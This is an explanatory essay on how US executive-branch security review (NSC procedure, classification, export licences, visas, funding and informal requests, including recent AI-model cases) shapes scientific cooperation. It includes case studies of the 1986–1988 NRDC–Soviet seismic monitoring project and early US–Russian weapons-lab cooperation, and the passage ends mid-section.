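# How executive-branch security review affects scientific cooperation between governments and research labs

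## What security review is and what powers it uses

In a security review, the executive branch decides on national-security grounds whether and how a planned scientific cooperation may go ahead. In 1991 the directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories wanted to start work with their Soviet counterparts and waited for an answer from the National Security Council (NSC), the US president's forum and staff for coordinating foreign, defence and security policy. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models by voluntary agreement with their developers.

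The power officials hold determines what they can do to a project. Applicants for an export licence can count on a timetable and written reasons for any refusal, unlike companies that get an informal request from the White House.

### From a department to the president

In the United States, a proposal to work with foreigners usually starts in the department that owns or funds the laboratory. This is the Department of Energy for the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Department of Commerce for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. That department can reject a proposal on its own, but often can't approve one alone because the proposal also concerns another department. The Defense Department is concerned with military information, and the State Department with relations with the other country. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, any department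 must also consult the Secretary of State before signing an international agreement.

The interagency process is the procedure for getting several departments to agree, and NSC staff usually run it. The current rules are in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that President Trump signed on his first day back in office. Policy Coordination Committees do most of the daily work. Their members are officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank, and a member of the NSC staff chairs each one. Above them is the Deputies Committee, for the departments' second-ranking officials, and then the Principals Committee, for cabinet members, which the national security adviser chairs. The highest level is the NSC itself, which advises the president, who chairs it and makes the decision.

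The Principals Committee reaches consensus when every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. One formal objection sends the matter up to the NSC. Members vote separately on whether the president needs to see the issue, and a single dissent in that vote also sends it up.

An objection of that kind leaves a record and moves the proposal along. A less visible way to delay a proposal is to keep it off the agenda. Members of the Deputies and Principals Committees may propose items, but the chair decides which, if any, the committee takes up. At the level below, the chair of a Policy Coordination Committee chooses which departments to invite. The memorandum sets no time limit for a decision. Its only fixed periods concern the minutes, including the three business days a member has to dispute the record of a meeting in writing. Laboratories, universities and companies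 have no standing at any level, so they depend on a department to make their case.

The Secretary of Energy, whose department oversees the weapons laboratories, has a vote. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses both CAISI and the export-licensing office, isn't on the list of members, and neither is the president's science adviser. The national security adviser may ask either to attend.

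In late 2026, fewer people run this system than its formal design provides for, and more depends on who they are. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, had been acting national security adviser since 2025, and Trump made the appointment permanent on 22 September 2026, as Martinez reported in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (2026). Rubio therefore chairs the committee in which he also votes for the State Department, so a department that disagrees with State has to take its objection to the Secretary of State.

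His staff is small. Trump cut it from about 200 people to less than half that, according to CNN reporting relayed by Ynetnews in *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*. IBTimes UK's *Conspiracy Theorist Laura Loomer Helped Thin Trump's Security Council* notes that other outlets put the starting figure nearer 350, and names the NSC's director for technology and national security among the officials Trump dismissed in April 2025. A June 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, described most of the remaining staff as cut out of key decisions, but raised the possibility that Rubio would restore some of the NSC's influence by moving in his own aides. One of those aides, Mike Needham, is now a deputy national security adviser. When his fellow deputy Andy Baker announced his departure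 in August, Military Times' *White House national security official to depart administration* (2026) observed that the administration has often handled its biggest foreign-policy problems among the principals and delegated little. A laboratory's proposal therefore passes through fewer offices that could delay it, but fewer people have time to read it.

AI now also has its own channel. On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The director of national intelligence leads this force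 but is a non-voting adviser in the NSC's committees. A question about who may test a model could now reach the president without passing through any NSC committee.

### Classification and restricted data

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 governs ordinary classification. An official with delegated authority may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can describe the damage its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Nobody applies for classification, so there is no deadline. The official marks the document with a reason category and a declassification date. People with authorised access can challenge the marking within their agency, and an outsider can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to an interagency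 panel.

Restricted data is a separate category, defined by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for those weapons, and the use of such material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, unless the government has removed it from the category. In 1979 the government relied on this rule to obtain a court order blocking the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the article's author had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case only after others had published similar material.

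The government needs an agreement for cooperation under the Act, approved by the president, to share restricted data with another country. The Energy Department decides what information may be removed from the category, jointly with the Defense Department where the data mainly concern the military use of weapons. A laboratory that disagrees with the category's limits can ask the Energy Department to change them, but the interagency appeals panel has no jurisdiction over these decisions. Even unclassified help to a foreign nuclear programme can require the Energy Secretary's authorisation and the State Department's concurrence.

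Classification seldom ends a joint project. More often, scientists agree on a list of subjects to avoid, and the dispute is over how many subjects it must include.

### Export licences and the deemed-export rule

Export control laws require permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. For civilian items with possible military uses, exporters apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

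Under US export rules, technology can be exported without leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, a section of the export regulations, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, gives the example of an American engineer who transfers infrared camera technology to a Chinese colleague in the same building and may, in law, have exported it to China. The engineer needs a licence only if an actual shipment to China would need one. Green-card holders and naturalised citizens do not count as foreigners under the rule.

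These rules are harder to apply to people who have moved between countries. A physicist who grew up as an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the Commerce rules. Under the State Department's separate rules for arms, a release to the same physicist is an export to every country where he holds or has ever held citizenship, including Iran, and to any country where he is now a permanent resident, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If a person's status remains unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*. The rule also applies once the technology is abroad. A licence to a foreign laboratory normally covers its permanent employees of other nationalities, unless a condition on the licence excludes them. A temporary worker from a third country may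 need a separate licence.

Most academic scientists never encounter security review. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells its researchers that most university work involves no deemed export. The main reason is that the regulations exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

Of all the powers, licensing has the most exact timetable. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, every application must be decided or referred to the president within 90 days of registration. BIS has 9 days for an initial review. Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The text still gives the same role to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was abolished in 1999. If they disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting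 department has 5 days to appeal to an advisory committee, which has 11 days to vote. A department that disagrees with that vote has 5 days to appeal to a higher-ranking review board, which also has 11 days. The last appeal, to the president, must be made within 5 days, but the president has no deadline to decide it. The other time limits add up to 90 days.

In licensing, a department that sends no recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection, so the project can proceed. This differs from the NSC's committees, where a project is held back if a department doesn't respond.

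The 90-day clock stops, however, while the applicant answers questions, while officials check on the recipient, while a foreign government considers giving assurances about how it will use the item, and while the US government consults allies where an arrangement with them requires it. A case can therefore take well over 90 days under the rules.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant in writing within five days of that decision. The notice must give the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as secrecy allows, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS tells the applicant it has changed its mind. A licence normally lasts four years, but BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it at any time without notice.

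An applicant can appeal an export decision to the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the bureau's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, the applicant must file within 45 days, and the Under Secretary answers in writing, with reasons, "within a reasonable time". The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay, and the Under Secretary's answer is final. Courts offer little further recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. If a case does reach a judge, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

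BIS can also act faster by informing a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to the AI company Anthropic about two of its models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives the legal grounds as the 2018 Act's provision on emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the requirement was to run "until further notice", and Lutnick cited the laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. An applicant whom BIS turns down is therefore entitled to more explanation than a company that gets such a letter, even though the letter can stop the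 recipient's existing business overnight. If the company appealed, the appeal would go to an official who ranks below the Secretary.

### Visas, visits and travel

Joint work generally requires people to meet, so consular officers have a say in it. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, they must refuse a visa to anyone they have reasonable ground to believe is coming to evade export-control laws. When an applicant's field involves sensitive technology, an officer can hold the application while asking Washington for a security opinion, and no statute limits the delay. A scientist refused on security grounds has no right to know why, and courts almost never review consular refusals, a position the Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of State v. Muñoz* in 2024. The president can also bar a whole class of people by proclamation, as Trump did in 2020 with Chinese graduate students and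 researchers he linked to China's military. An institution that petitions to hire a foreign researcher on certain work visas must certify whether the job will require an export licence, as the New Mexico Consortium explains.

A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If a visa for a three-day workshop arrives weeks after the workshop ends, the applicant has missed it even though nobody refused the visa.

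A foreign scientist needs the Energy Department's approval to visit one of its laboratories. By statute, the department must complete a background review before it admits a citizen of a country on its sensitive list to anything but the public areas. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2025 and closed the nuclear weapons laboratories to citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver. Laboratory staff also need the department's approval for official trips abroad. The department makes these decisions largely as an employer and a landlord. Foreign visitors can't expect written reasons or an appeal.

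### Money and informal requests

A government can stop a project by declining to fund it. Sometimes Congress restricts what the executive can fund. Since 2011, NASA's funding laws have barred the agency from bilateral work with China unless a statute authorises the activity or NASA certifies to Congress, at least 30 days ahead and after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology with security implications. More often, a department chooses among proposals and doesn't have to give a security reason for those it rejects. An existing grant has more protection. Under the government-wide grant rules as revised in 2024, an agency may end an award that no longer fits its priorities if the award's terms allow this, but it must give written reasons and let the recipient object. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's ability to withhold money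 that Congress has appropriated, but it protects Congress's choices and gives little help to a single laboratory.

The government's lightest tool is an informal request, which needs no statute or signature and can come from any official with enough standing. It comes with no deadline or reasons, and the recipient can't appeal it because there is no legal act to challenge. The recipient is free to refuse, but its willingness to do so depends on what else the government could do to it. In late June 2026, an AI developer (not Anthropic) announced that it had shown its new models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step", Mondaq reports. The announcement came two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. There is no record of whether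 the letter influenced the company, but the company very likely knew about it.

### National Security Decision Directive 189

One presidential directive favors open research. In the early 1980s, American officials wanted to restrict the publication even of unclassified research because they feared the Soviet bloc was harvesting it, and universities resisted. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, traces the dispute to a 1976 Defense Science Board report. President Reagan largely settled it with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

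The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. The policy is that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, the mechanism is classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

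Those last words leave a loophole. Export control rests on statute, so an official who wants to restrict unclassified research can argue that the directive leaves him free to use it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already warning of this loophole in both the directive and the memorandum that went to the cabinet with it. Later export regulations have mostly closed it by exempting publishable research, but the Commerce Department wrote that exemption and can change it.

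The directive's coverage is also limited to information from research that the government funds. It doesn't oblige anyone to issue a visa, approve a trip or pay for a project. It doesn't protect nuclear weapons design or proprietary work such as an unreleased commercial AI model. Because it is only a directive, any president may revoke it, though none seems to have wanted to. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote in the *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (2001) that it "shall remain in effect" while the new administration reviewed its export policy.

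### Five outcomes

A security review can end in approval, a narrowing of topics, delay, refusal, or the suspension of work already under way. These outcomes can overlap. BIS often approves projects with conditions, and a condition that removes the interesting half of a project is in effect a narrowing. Unlike a refusal, a delay gives the scientists nothing to contest or plan around, because nobody with authority has said yes or no. Delay is also the easiest outcome to bring about, since under most of the procedures above it requires no decision.

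Suspension differs from refusal in practice, even where the legal text is similar. By the time a project is suspended, people have moved house, bought equipment and shared information, and the partner who loses access has to wonder whether the next project could be suspended too.

### What review protects and what it costs

The obvious argument for review is that it guards against espionage. Reagan's directive cites intelligence studies which found that research at universities and federal laboratories was a small but significant target for Eastern Bloc collectors. It also cites a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, which concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. That conclusion is less relevant where review matters most, because the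 panel studied work that scientists were going to publish anyway, unlike the work of a warhead laboratory or a company with an unreleased model.

Reviewers can also see limits that participants can't. Two harmless facts may together reveal a secret, and the scientist who mentions the second may not know that a colleague mentioned the first. A government also needs a single foreign policy, and a laboratory director who offers a foreign institute a joint project doesn't know what the State Department is trying to get from that country at the time and shouldn't guess.

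Scientists, however, complain of lost time, lost trust, and decisions made by people far removed from the science. The last complaint has some substance, because neither the science adviser nor the Commerce Secretary is a member of the NSC. The small NSC's recent record also gives it some support, although that evidence comes from war planning. Former officials told CNN, according to Ynetnews, that a narrow circle had underestimated the chance that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, a scenario the US military had rehearsed for years. Two of them acknowledged that a small council can act faster in a crisis.

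Hoefer raises a further objection to review by private letter in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). He argues that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that the precedents can become a framework before anyone has publicly proposed one or let the affected parties comment. He acknowledges that events often move faster than rulemaking when a technology develops this quickly. The objection still applies to outside laboratories, which can't follow a rule they have never seen.

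The arguments from espionage and secrecy support refusing a project, and support narrowing it even more strongly, but they do little to justify delay. A reviewer who has found a risk can name it, at least to people with clearances, and one who has found none after a year has a weak case for taking another. Only the argument from foreign policy gives a government a reason to leave scientists without an answer, because the government may want to keep the project as something to offer or withhold.

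## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, 1986–1988

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned against nuclear testing, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers around each country's main nuclear test site. The Reagan administration licensed the instruments for export in just over a week. It then kept Soviet scientists from working at the American sites until April 1988, using their visas to pressure Moscow to accept a different way of measuring tests.

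### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974, banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Neither had come into force by the 1980s, though the United States and the Soviet Union had observed both since 1977, according to Van Der Vink and Paine's *The politics of verification* (1993). Many in the Reagan administration didn't believe that the Soviet Union was complying with either treaty. Siegfried Hecker, who became director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1986, recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) that about 160 claims of cheating, from both sides, were on file in Geneva.

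The American charge rested on seismology. Stations thousands of kilometres away recorded the compression waves (P waves) from a Soviet test, and analysts estimated the bomb's yield from their size. The usual relation is m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and b is roughly 0.75. The constant a depends on the ground the wave has crossed. The upper mantle under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less of the wave than the mantle under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a bigger signal there. An analyst who applies Nevada's constant to a Kazakh explosion will therefore overestimate the yield. If the two constants differ by 0.3, the estimate is about 2.5 times too high, and a legal test of 100 kilotons appears to be an illegal one of 250.

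Cochran (1987) argued in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the government had corrected too little for this difference, and that with a better correction the evidence of Soviet violations had "evaporated". Thomas Cochran was the NRDC physicist who ran the project, so he had a stake in that conclusion. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who helped start the project, later described the cheating dispute as "an artificial problem" of the administration's own making, in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Frank von Hippel* (2026), part of a Columbia University series on nuclear disarmament.

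Officials drew the opposite lesson from how much depended on a disputed correction. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports the US government's position that seismic readings weren't accurate enough to verify either treaty. Officials wanted to measure the explosion at the test site itself, with a method called CORRTEX ("continuous reflectometry for radius versus time").

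To measure a test's yield with CORRTEX, a crew lowers a coaxial cable into a second hole near the one that holds the bomb. Equipment at the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their reflections to measure the cable's length. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening the intact part. The rate of shortening gives the speed of the shock wave, which analysts use to calculate the yield. Los Alamos staff began work on the method in 1975 and first used it on an American test in 1976. Reagan proposed it for Soviet tests in a 1984 speech at the United Nations.

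CORRTEX also had limits. Cochran explained that for explosions of 75 to 150 kilotons, the useful measurements come from a zone a few tens of metres from the bomb. For smaller bombs, this zone is too close to the bomb for the method to work well. Soviet experts objected that a visiting team would have to rely on its hosts for information about the rock and the position of the bomb. Without good information, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so by this argument CORRTEX would work well only if the host government was honest.

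The choice of instrument was also partly a choice between limiting tests and banning them. CORRTEX can only measure a test that the other side has announced and allowed foreigners to attend, so it suits a treaty that allows tests below a limit. Seismometers can detect unannounced tests, which verifying a complete ban would require. NRDC and the Soviet leadership wanted a complete ban. The Reagan administration held that a ban wasn't worth discussing as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons for its security, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987).

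### The agreement of May 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing in the summer of 1985 and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify the suspension. That autumn, on a bus in Copenhagen, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy, suggested to von Hippel that a private group monitor the suspension. Cochran already had a similar idea. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let scientists set up stations around both test sites, but he abandoned them when a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium.

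Three groups took up the idea at a workshop in Moscow in May. An international association of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States also stopped testing, which it was not going to do. NRDC set no such condition, and it had brought its chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organisation immediately. Cochran presented the plan on 22 May, and DeWind and Velikhov signed the agreement on 28 May. It provided for three jointly staffed stations near the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and three around the Nevada Test Site.

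Before the trip, DeWind and Cochran briefed John Whitehead, the US deputy secretary of state, and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Whitehead answered with a short letter that asked them to keep US policy in mind and neither endorsed nor opposed the project, as Cochran recalled in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026). They took this as permission to go ahead. News of the trip seems not to have reached everyone at the Pentagon. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide working for a test ban, recalled forty years later that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had angrily asked him whether American scientists were running around the Soviet Union without his knowledge (CNDSI Oral History Project, *Interview with Christopher Paine*, 2026).

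NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. The Commerce Department approved their export quickly, despite what Physics Today called the administration's "unenthusiastic attitude" to the project. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the department had licensed similar equipment, five digital seismic systems, for export to the Soviet Union in 1970.

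### Limits on the Soviet side

The American team reached Moscow in early July with some 20 tons of equipment and learned that it did not have permission to continue to Kazakhstan. Velikhov, who was in hospital, had invited the Americans without all the approvals he needed. Cochran said in his 1987 talk that Velikhov had Soviet government approval for the "basic idea" by the day of the signing, but in 2026 he said that Velikhov never got all the approvals. Cochran and a Soviet geophysicist resolved the problem with a memorandum, signed by Cochran and Velikhov, stating that the research didn't require recording nuclear tests. On 9 July the scientists set up their first station at Karkaralinsk. By the end of August they had three, all within about 200 kilometres of the test site.

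The project probably survived because it moved quickly. According to von Hippel, who heard the story from Velikhov, Gorbachev took the matter to the Politburo only in July and met resistance from hardliners. When he told Velikhov that perhaps the project couldn't go ahead, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

The concession in the memorandum began to disrupt the project when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. A few days before each test, a military official flew to every station and sealed the instruments. He returned the day after the test, but the Americans had trouble getting their staff back to restart the equipment. Over the next two months, the stations were not operating about half the time.

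So NRDC's stations couldn't record the Soviet explosions that the two governments were arguing about, but they could still record American ones. A P wave loses the same share of its strength between Nevada and Kazakhstan whichever way it travels, so scientists could use measurements of Nevada tests with known yields to correct their estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran said the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. The shutdowns also had an unplanned benefit, because an order to switch off the stations effectively gave outsiders advance notice of a Soviet test, which they had never had.

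The Soviet side later relaxed its terms. Under a second agreement, in June 1987, the partners were to operate five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site and could use them to record Soviet nuclear tests. Academy staff would run the stations from July 1988, with occasional American help. In early September 1987 the Soviets also set off three chemical explosions, two of 10 tons and one of 20, near the test site for the existing stations to record.

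The explosions addressed the hardest problem in verifying a ban, which is that a country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavern. Seismologists call this decoupling. The scientists chose chemical charges that would produce signals comparable to those of a muffled one-kiloton bomb. All three stations picked up strong signals, including the high frequencies that help to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Waves from an earthquake near New Zealand happened to arrive moments before those from one of the blasts, and the two were easy to tell apart. Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, concluded that the stations could detect a muffled one-kiloton test over an area of more than 3 million square kilometres. He was extrapolating from three blasts in one region where seismic waves travel unusually well, but the result was consistent with an estimate he and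 two colleagues had published in 1986. They had estimated that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton.

### Visas for the Soviet team

The American half of the exchange was supposed to follow quickly. In July 1986, Cochran expected Soviet scientists to arrive in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. By September, the Soviet team was hoping to install its equipment in January or February 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

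NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists that September to help choose the sites. The administration made no decision on their visas until after they were due to leave for the United States, and then attached conditions. The scientists couldn't visit any of the proposed sites unless they first went to the Nevada Test Site and watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. If they declined, they could stay in the country for only seven days. The Soviet government refused to let them attend.

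In October 1986, Cochran told reporters that US officials had barred the visitors from the sites because they didn't represent the Soviet government, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times (1986). That reason is hard to reconcile with the visa condition. Reagan had offered the demonstration to the Soviet government that spring as part of a negotiation over the treaty, and scientists who didn't represent that government could hardly accept on its behalf. They weren't experts in CORRTEX either. NRDC argued in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that the administration was trying to force its main demand on nuclear testing. NRDC had offered to hand the whole project over to the US government. Officials weren't united, since the report also mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from inside the executive branch. Cochran has since blamed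 Perle for the visa condition.

The Soviet scientists came in November anyway and spent their week in La Jolla, California, where the two teams used slides, rock samples and geological maps to choose three sites. In February 1987 seismologists from the University of Nevada placed temporary instruments at all three and began recording without the Soviet scientists. NRDC then invited three Soviet colleagues to stay for two months and help build the permanent stations, and the administration set the same terms as before.

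Velikhov tried to give the administration some of what it wanted. On 12 February he held a workshop in Moscow on measuring yields, at which Soviet specialists presented papers on CORRTEX. He invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, but they didn't come. He then proposed another meeting and asked them to suggest a time and place. NRDC took the offer to the State Department and pointed out that the Soviet side was now willing to send people who understood the method. The department didn't lift the restrictions, and the three seismologists still had no visas in November 1987.

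The restrictions loosened soon afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987) reported that four Soviet scientists were in Reno that December to review data from the Nevada stations. In April 1988, a team of nine set up a station at Deep Springs, a remote California valley about 120 miles from the test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Testing Verification*. The team had first waited in Reno for much of a week for US Customs to release its equipment. The partners scheduled chemical explosions of up to 15 tons for 29 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. An NRDC lawyer told reporters that the Soviets finally had the freedom that American scientists had enjoyed in the Soviet Union for almost two years.

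Most of the fieldwork that the visa conditions blocked eventually took place, more than a year late. The joint staffing of the Nevada stations in 1987 never happened. NRDC had designed the exchange to show that scientists could monitor a halt in testing, but the Soviet halt had ended fourteen months before Soviet seismologists reached their American site.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments also held official talks. Their scientists met in Geneva in July 1986, the same month the first private station was set up. Don Eilers, who helped develop CORRTEX, recalled that in the early talks the two sides mostly looked at each other across the table.

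On 17 September 1987, during a visit to Washington by the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, the two governments agreed to negotiate in stages. They would first improve the verification of existing treaties, then discuss lower limits on testing, with the ultimate aim of ending it. Both governments made concessions, since the Soviet Union had resisted reopening a treaty that both countries had already signed and the Reagan administration had refused to discuss a complete ban.

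As part of this process, the governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would use instruments beside the bomb to measure one American and one Soviet nuclear explosion. In January 1988 a delegation of twenty Americans went to the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. According to Hecker, they were the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site, which hardliners in Washington considered "a pretty big deal". NRDC's stations were outside the site. The governments signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit that May. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

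Both teams installed their cables, took their measurements and compared results. This showed that a foreign crew could work within metres of another country's bomb without ruining the test, which had looked politically impossible a few years earlier. It is less clear whether CORRTEX was more accurate than seismology, as its supporters had claimed. Paine told the CNDSI Oral History Project that the seismic estimates turned out to be better. Cochran had heard the same from seismologists but said he didn't know whether it was true. Neither man gave figures, and both had spent years arguing for seismology.

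Van Der Vink and Paine note that the negotiations changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. In 1990 the Senate approved both treaties. The new rules let each country use cables at the other's test site and take readings from seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaties came into force that December, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the United States never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the treaty it had delayed to secure the method's use. The experiment's more lasting effect may have been the friendships it began between American and Soviet weapons scientists.

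### Who should do the verifying

Paine sees the official experiment as an attempt to take verification away from the private scientists and move it into a channel where officials felt more comfortable. On 8 August 1986, with the first stations running in Kazakhstan, the House voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Paine had put up a display about the project in the lobby that members passed through on their way to vote. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October, but Paine argues that continued pressure from Congress forced Reagan into the staged negotiations.

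Physics Today suggested at the time that the project may have helped restart the talks, and the timing is consistent with this. But Reagan had proposed on-site measurement in 1984, two years before NRDC signed anything, and relations between the two governments were improving for many other reasons. The private project made it harder for officials to claim that the Soviets would never accept monitors on their soil, and so harder for them to do nothing. It may have had a similar effect in Moscow. Viktor Mikhailov, who ran the Soviet institute that made instruments for nuclear tests, sat in on the May 1986 meeting and later became a leading figure in the joint experiment. Von Hippel thinks the meeting may have made him more willing to work with Americans.

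The case for keeping verification in government hands is stronger than NRDC's supporters tend to admit. The accusation of cheating concerned Soviet tests, and the Soviet military switched off NRDC's instruments during those tests. As a private group, NRDC had nothing to bargain with, whereas the US government could offer access to its own test site in return. NRDC and its partner also had causes to promote, and Cochran acknowledges that Velikhov was using the Americans to advance Gorbachev's policy of openness. There was also a possible security risk, since the Soviets could use the Nevada readings to improve their estimates of American yields.

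This does little to justify the visa conditions. They didn't keep the Nevada readings secret, because NRDC's instruments were already recording on private and public land outside the test site, and NRDC planned to share the data with Moscow. The conditions gave the administration leverage, and in September 1987 it got the verification talks it wanted. But the leverage seems unlikely to have been the reason, since the Soviet government had by then twice refused to let its seismologists attend the demonstration. *The politics of verification* goes further and argues that the main obstacle to limits on testing was always that successive administrations wouldn't face the question of whether to stop developing new weapons, not whether verification would work. Paine, one of its two authors, worked for NRDC by then.

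In the spring of 1988 both projects ran at the same time, with Soviet seismologists at Deep Springs and Soviet weapons technicians at the Nevada Test Site. The government came to want the private group's data. After two or three years, Paine drafted legislation for Senator Edward Kennedy that moved the seismic project to the US Air Force, which paid the Scripps team to continue the work.

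## American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, 1990–1994

Soviet weapons scientists first proposed joint research to their American counterparts in 1988, during the Joint Verification Experiment. The US government approved none of it until March 1992, when it allowed only basic science. The Los Alamos laboratory had to wait until the spring of 1994 for permission to help Russian institutes guard and count their plutonium and enriched uranium, the work that most interested its director, Siegfried Hecker. Security review caused part of the delay, though probably less than the American scientists' accounts suggest.

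The fullest of those accounts is a round table that Los Alamos Science published in 1996. In it, Hecker and ten colleagues described the beginnings of lab-to-lab cooperation, joint work that the laboratories arranged directly with each other. All eleven came from the same laboratory, most had pushed for the cooperation, and no Russians took part.

### Soviet offers

The offers came from two institutes in closed cities omitted from Soviet maps. Scientists at Arzamas-16, now Sarov, had built the first Soviet atomic bomb. Chelyabinsk-70, now Snezhinsk, was its rival, much as the Livermore laboratory in California is Los Alamos's rival. During the 1988 experiment, Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70 told Hecker over a meal in Nevada that they should do joint science instead of joint verification. He and two colleagues later spent most of an afternoon in Geneva showing the Americans diagrams of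 possible experiments.

In June 1989, Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at Arzamas-16, sent the first written offer, a letter to Max Fowler at Los Alamos suggesting a joint programme on very strong magnetic fields. Both men had spent decades working on flux-compression generators, in which an electric current sets up a magnetic field inside a metal tube and explosives then crush the tube inwards. The field has too little time to leak out through the metal, so it gets stronger as the tube shrinks, by up to a hundred times if the tube is crushed to a hundredth of its cross-section. Both teams hoped to use such fields for controlled fusion.

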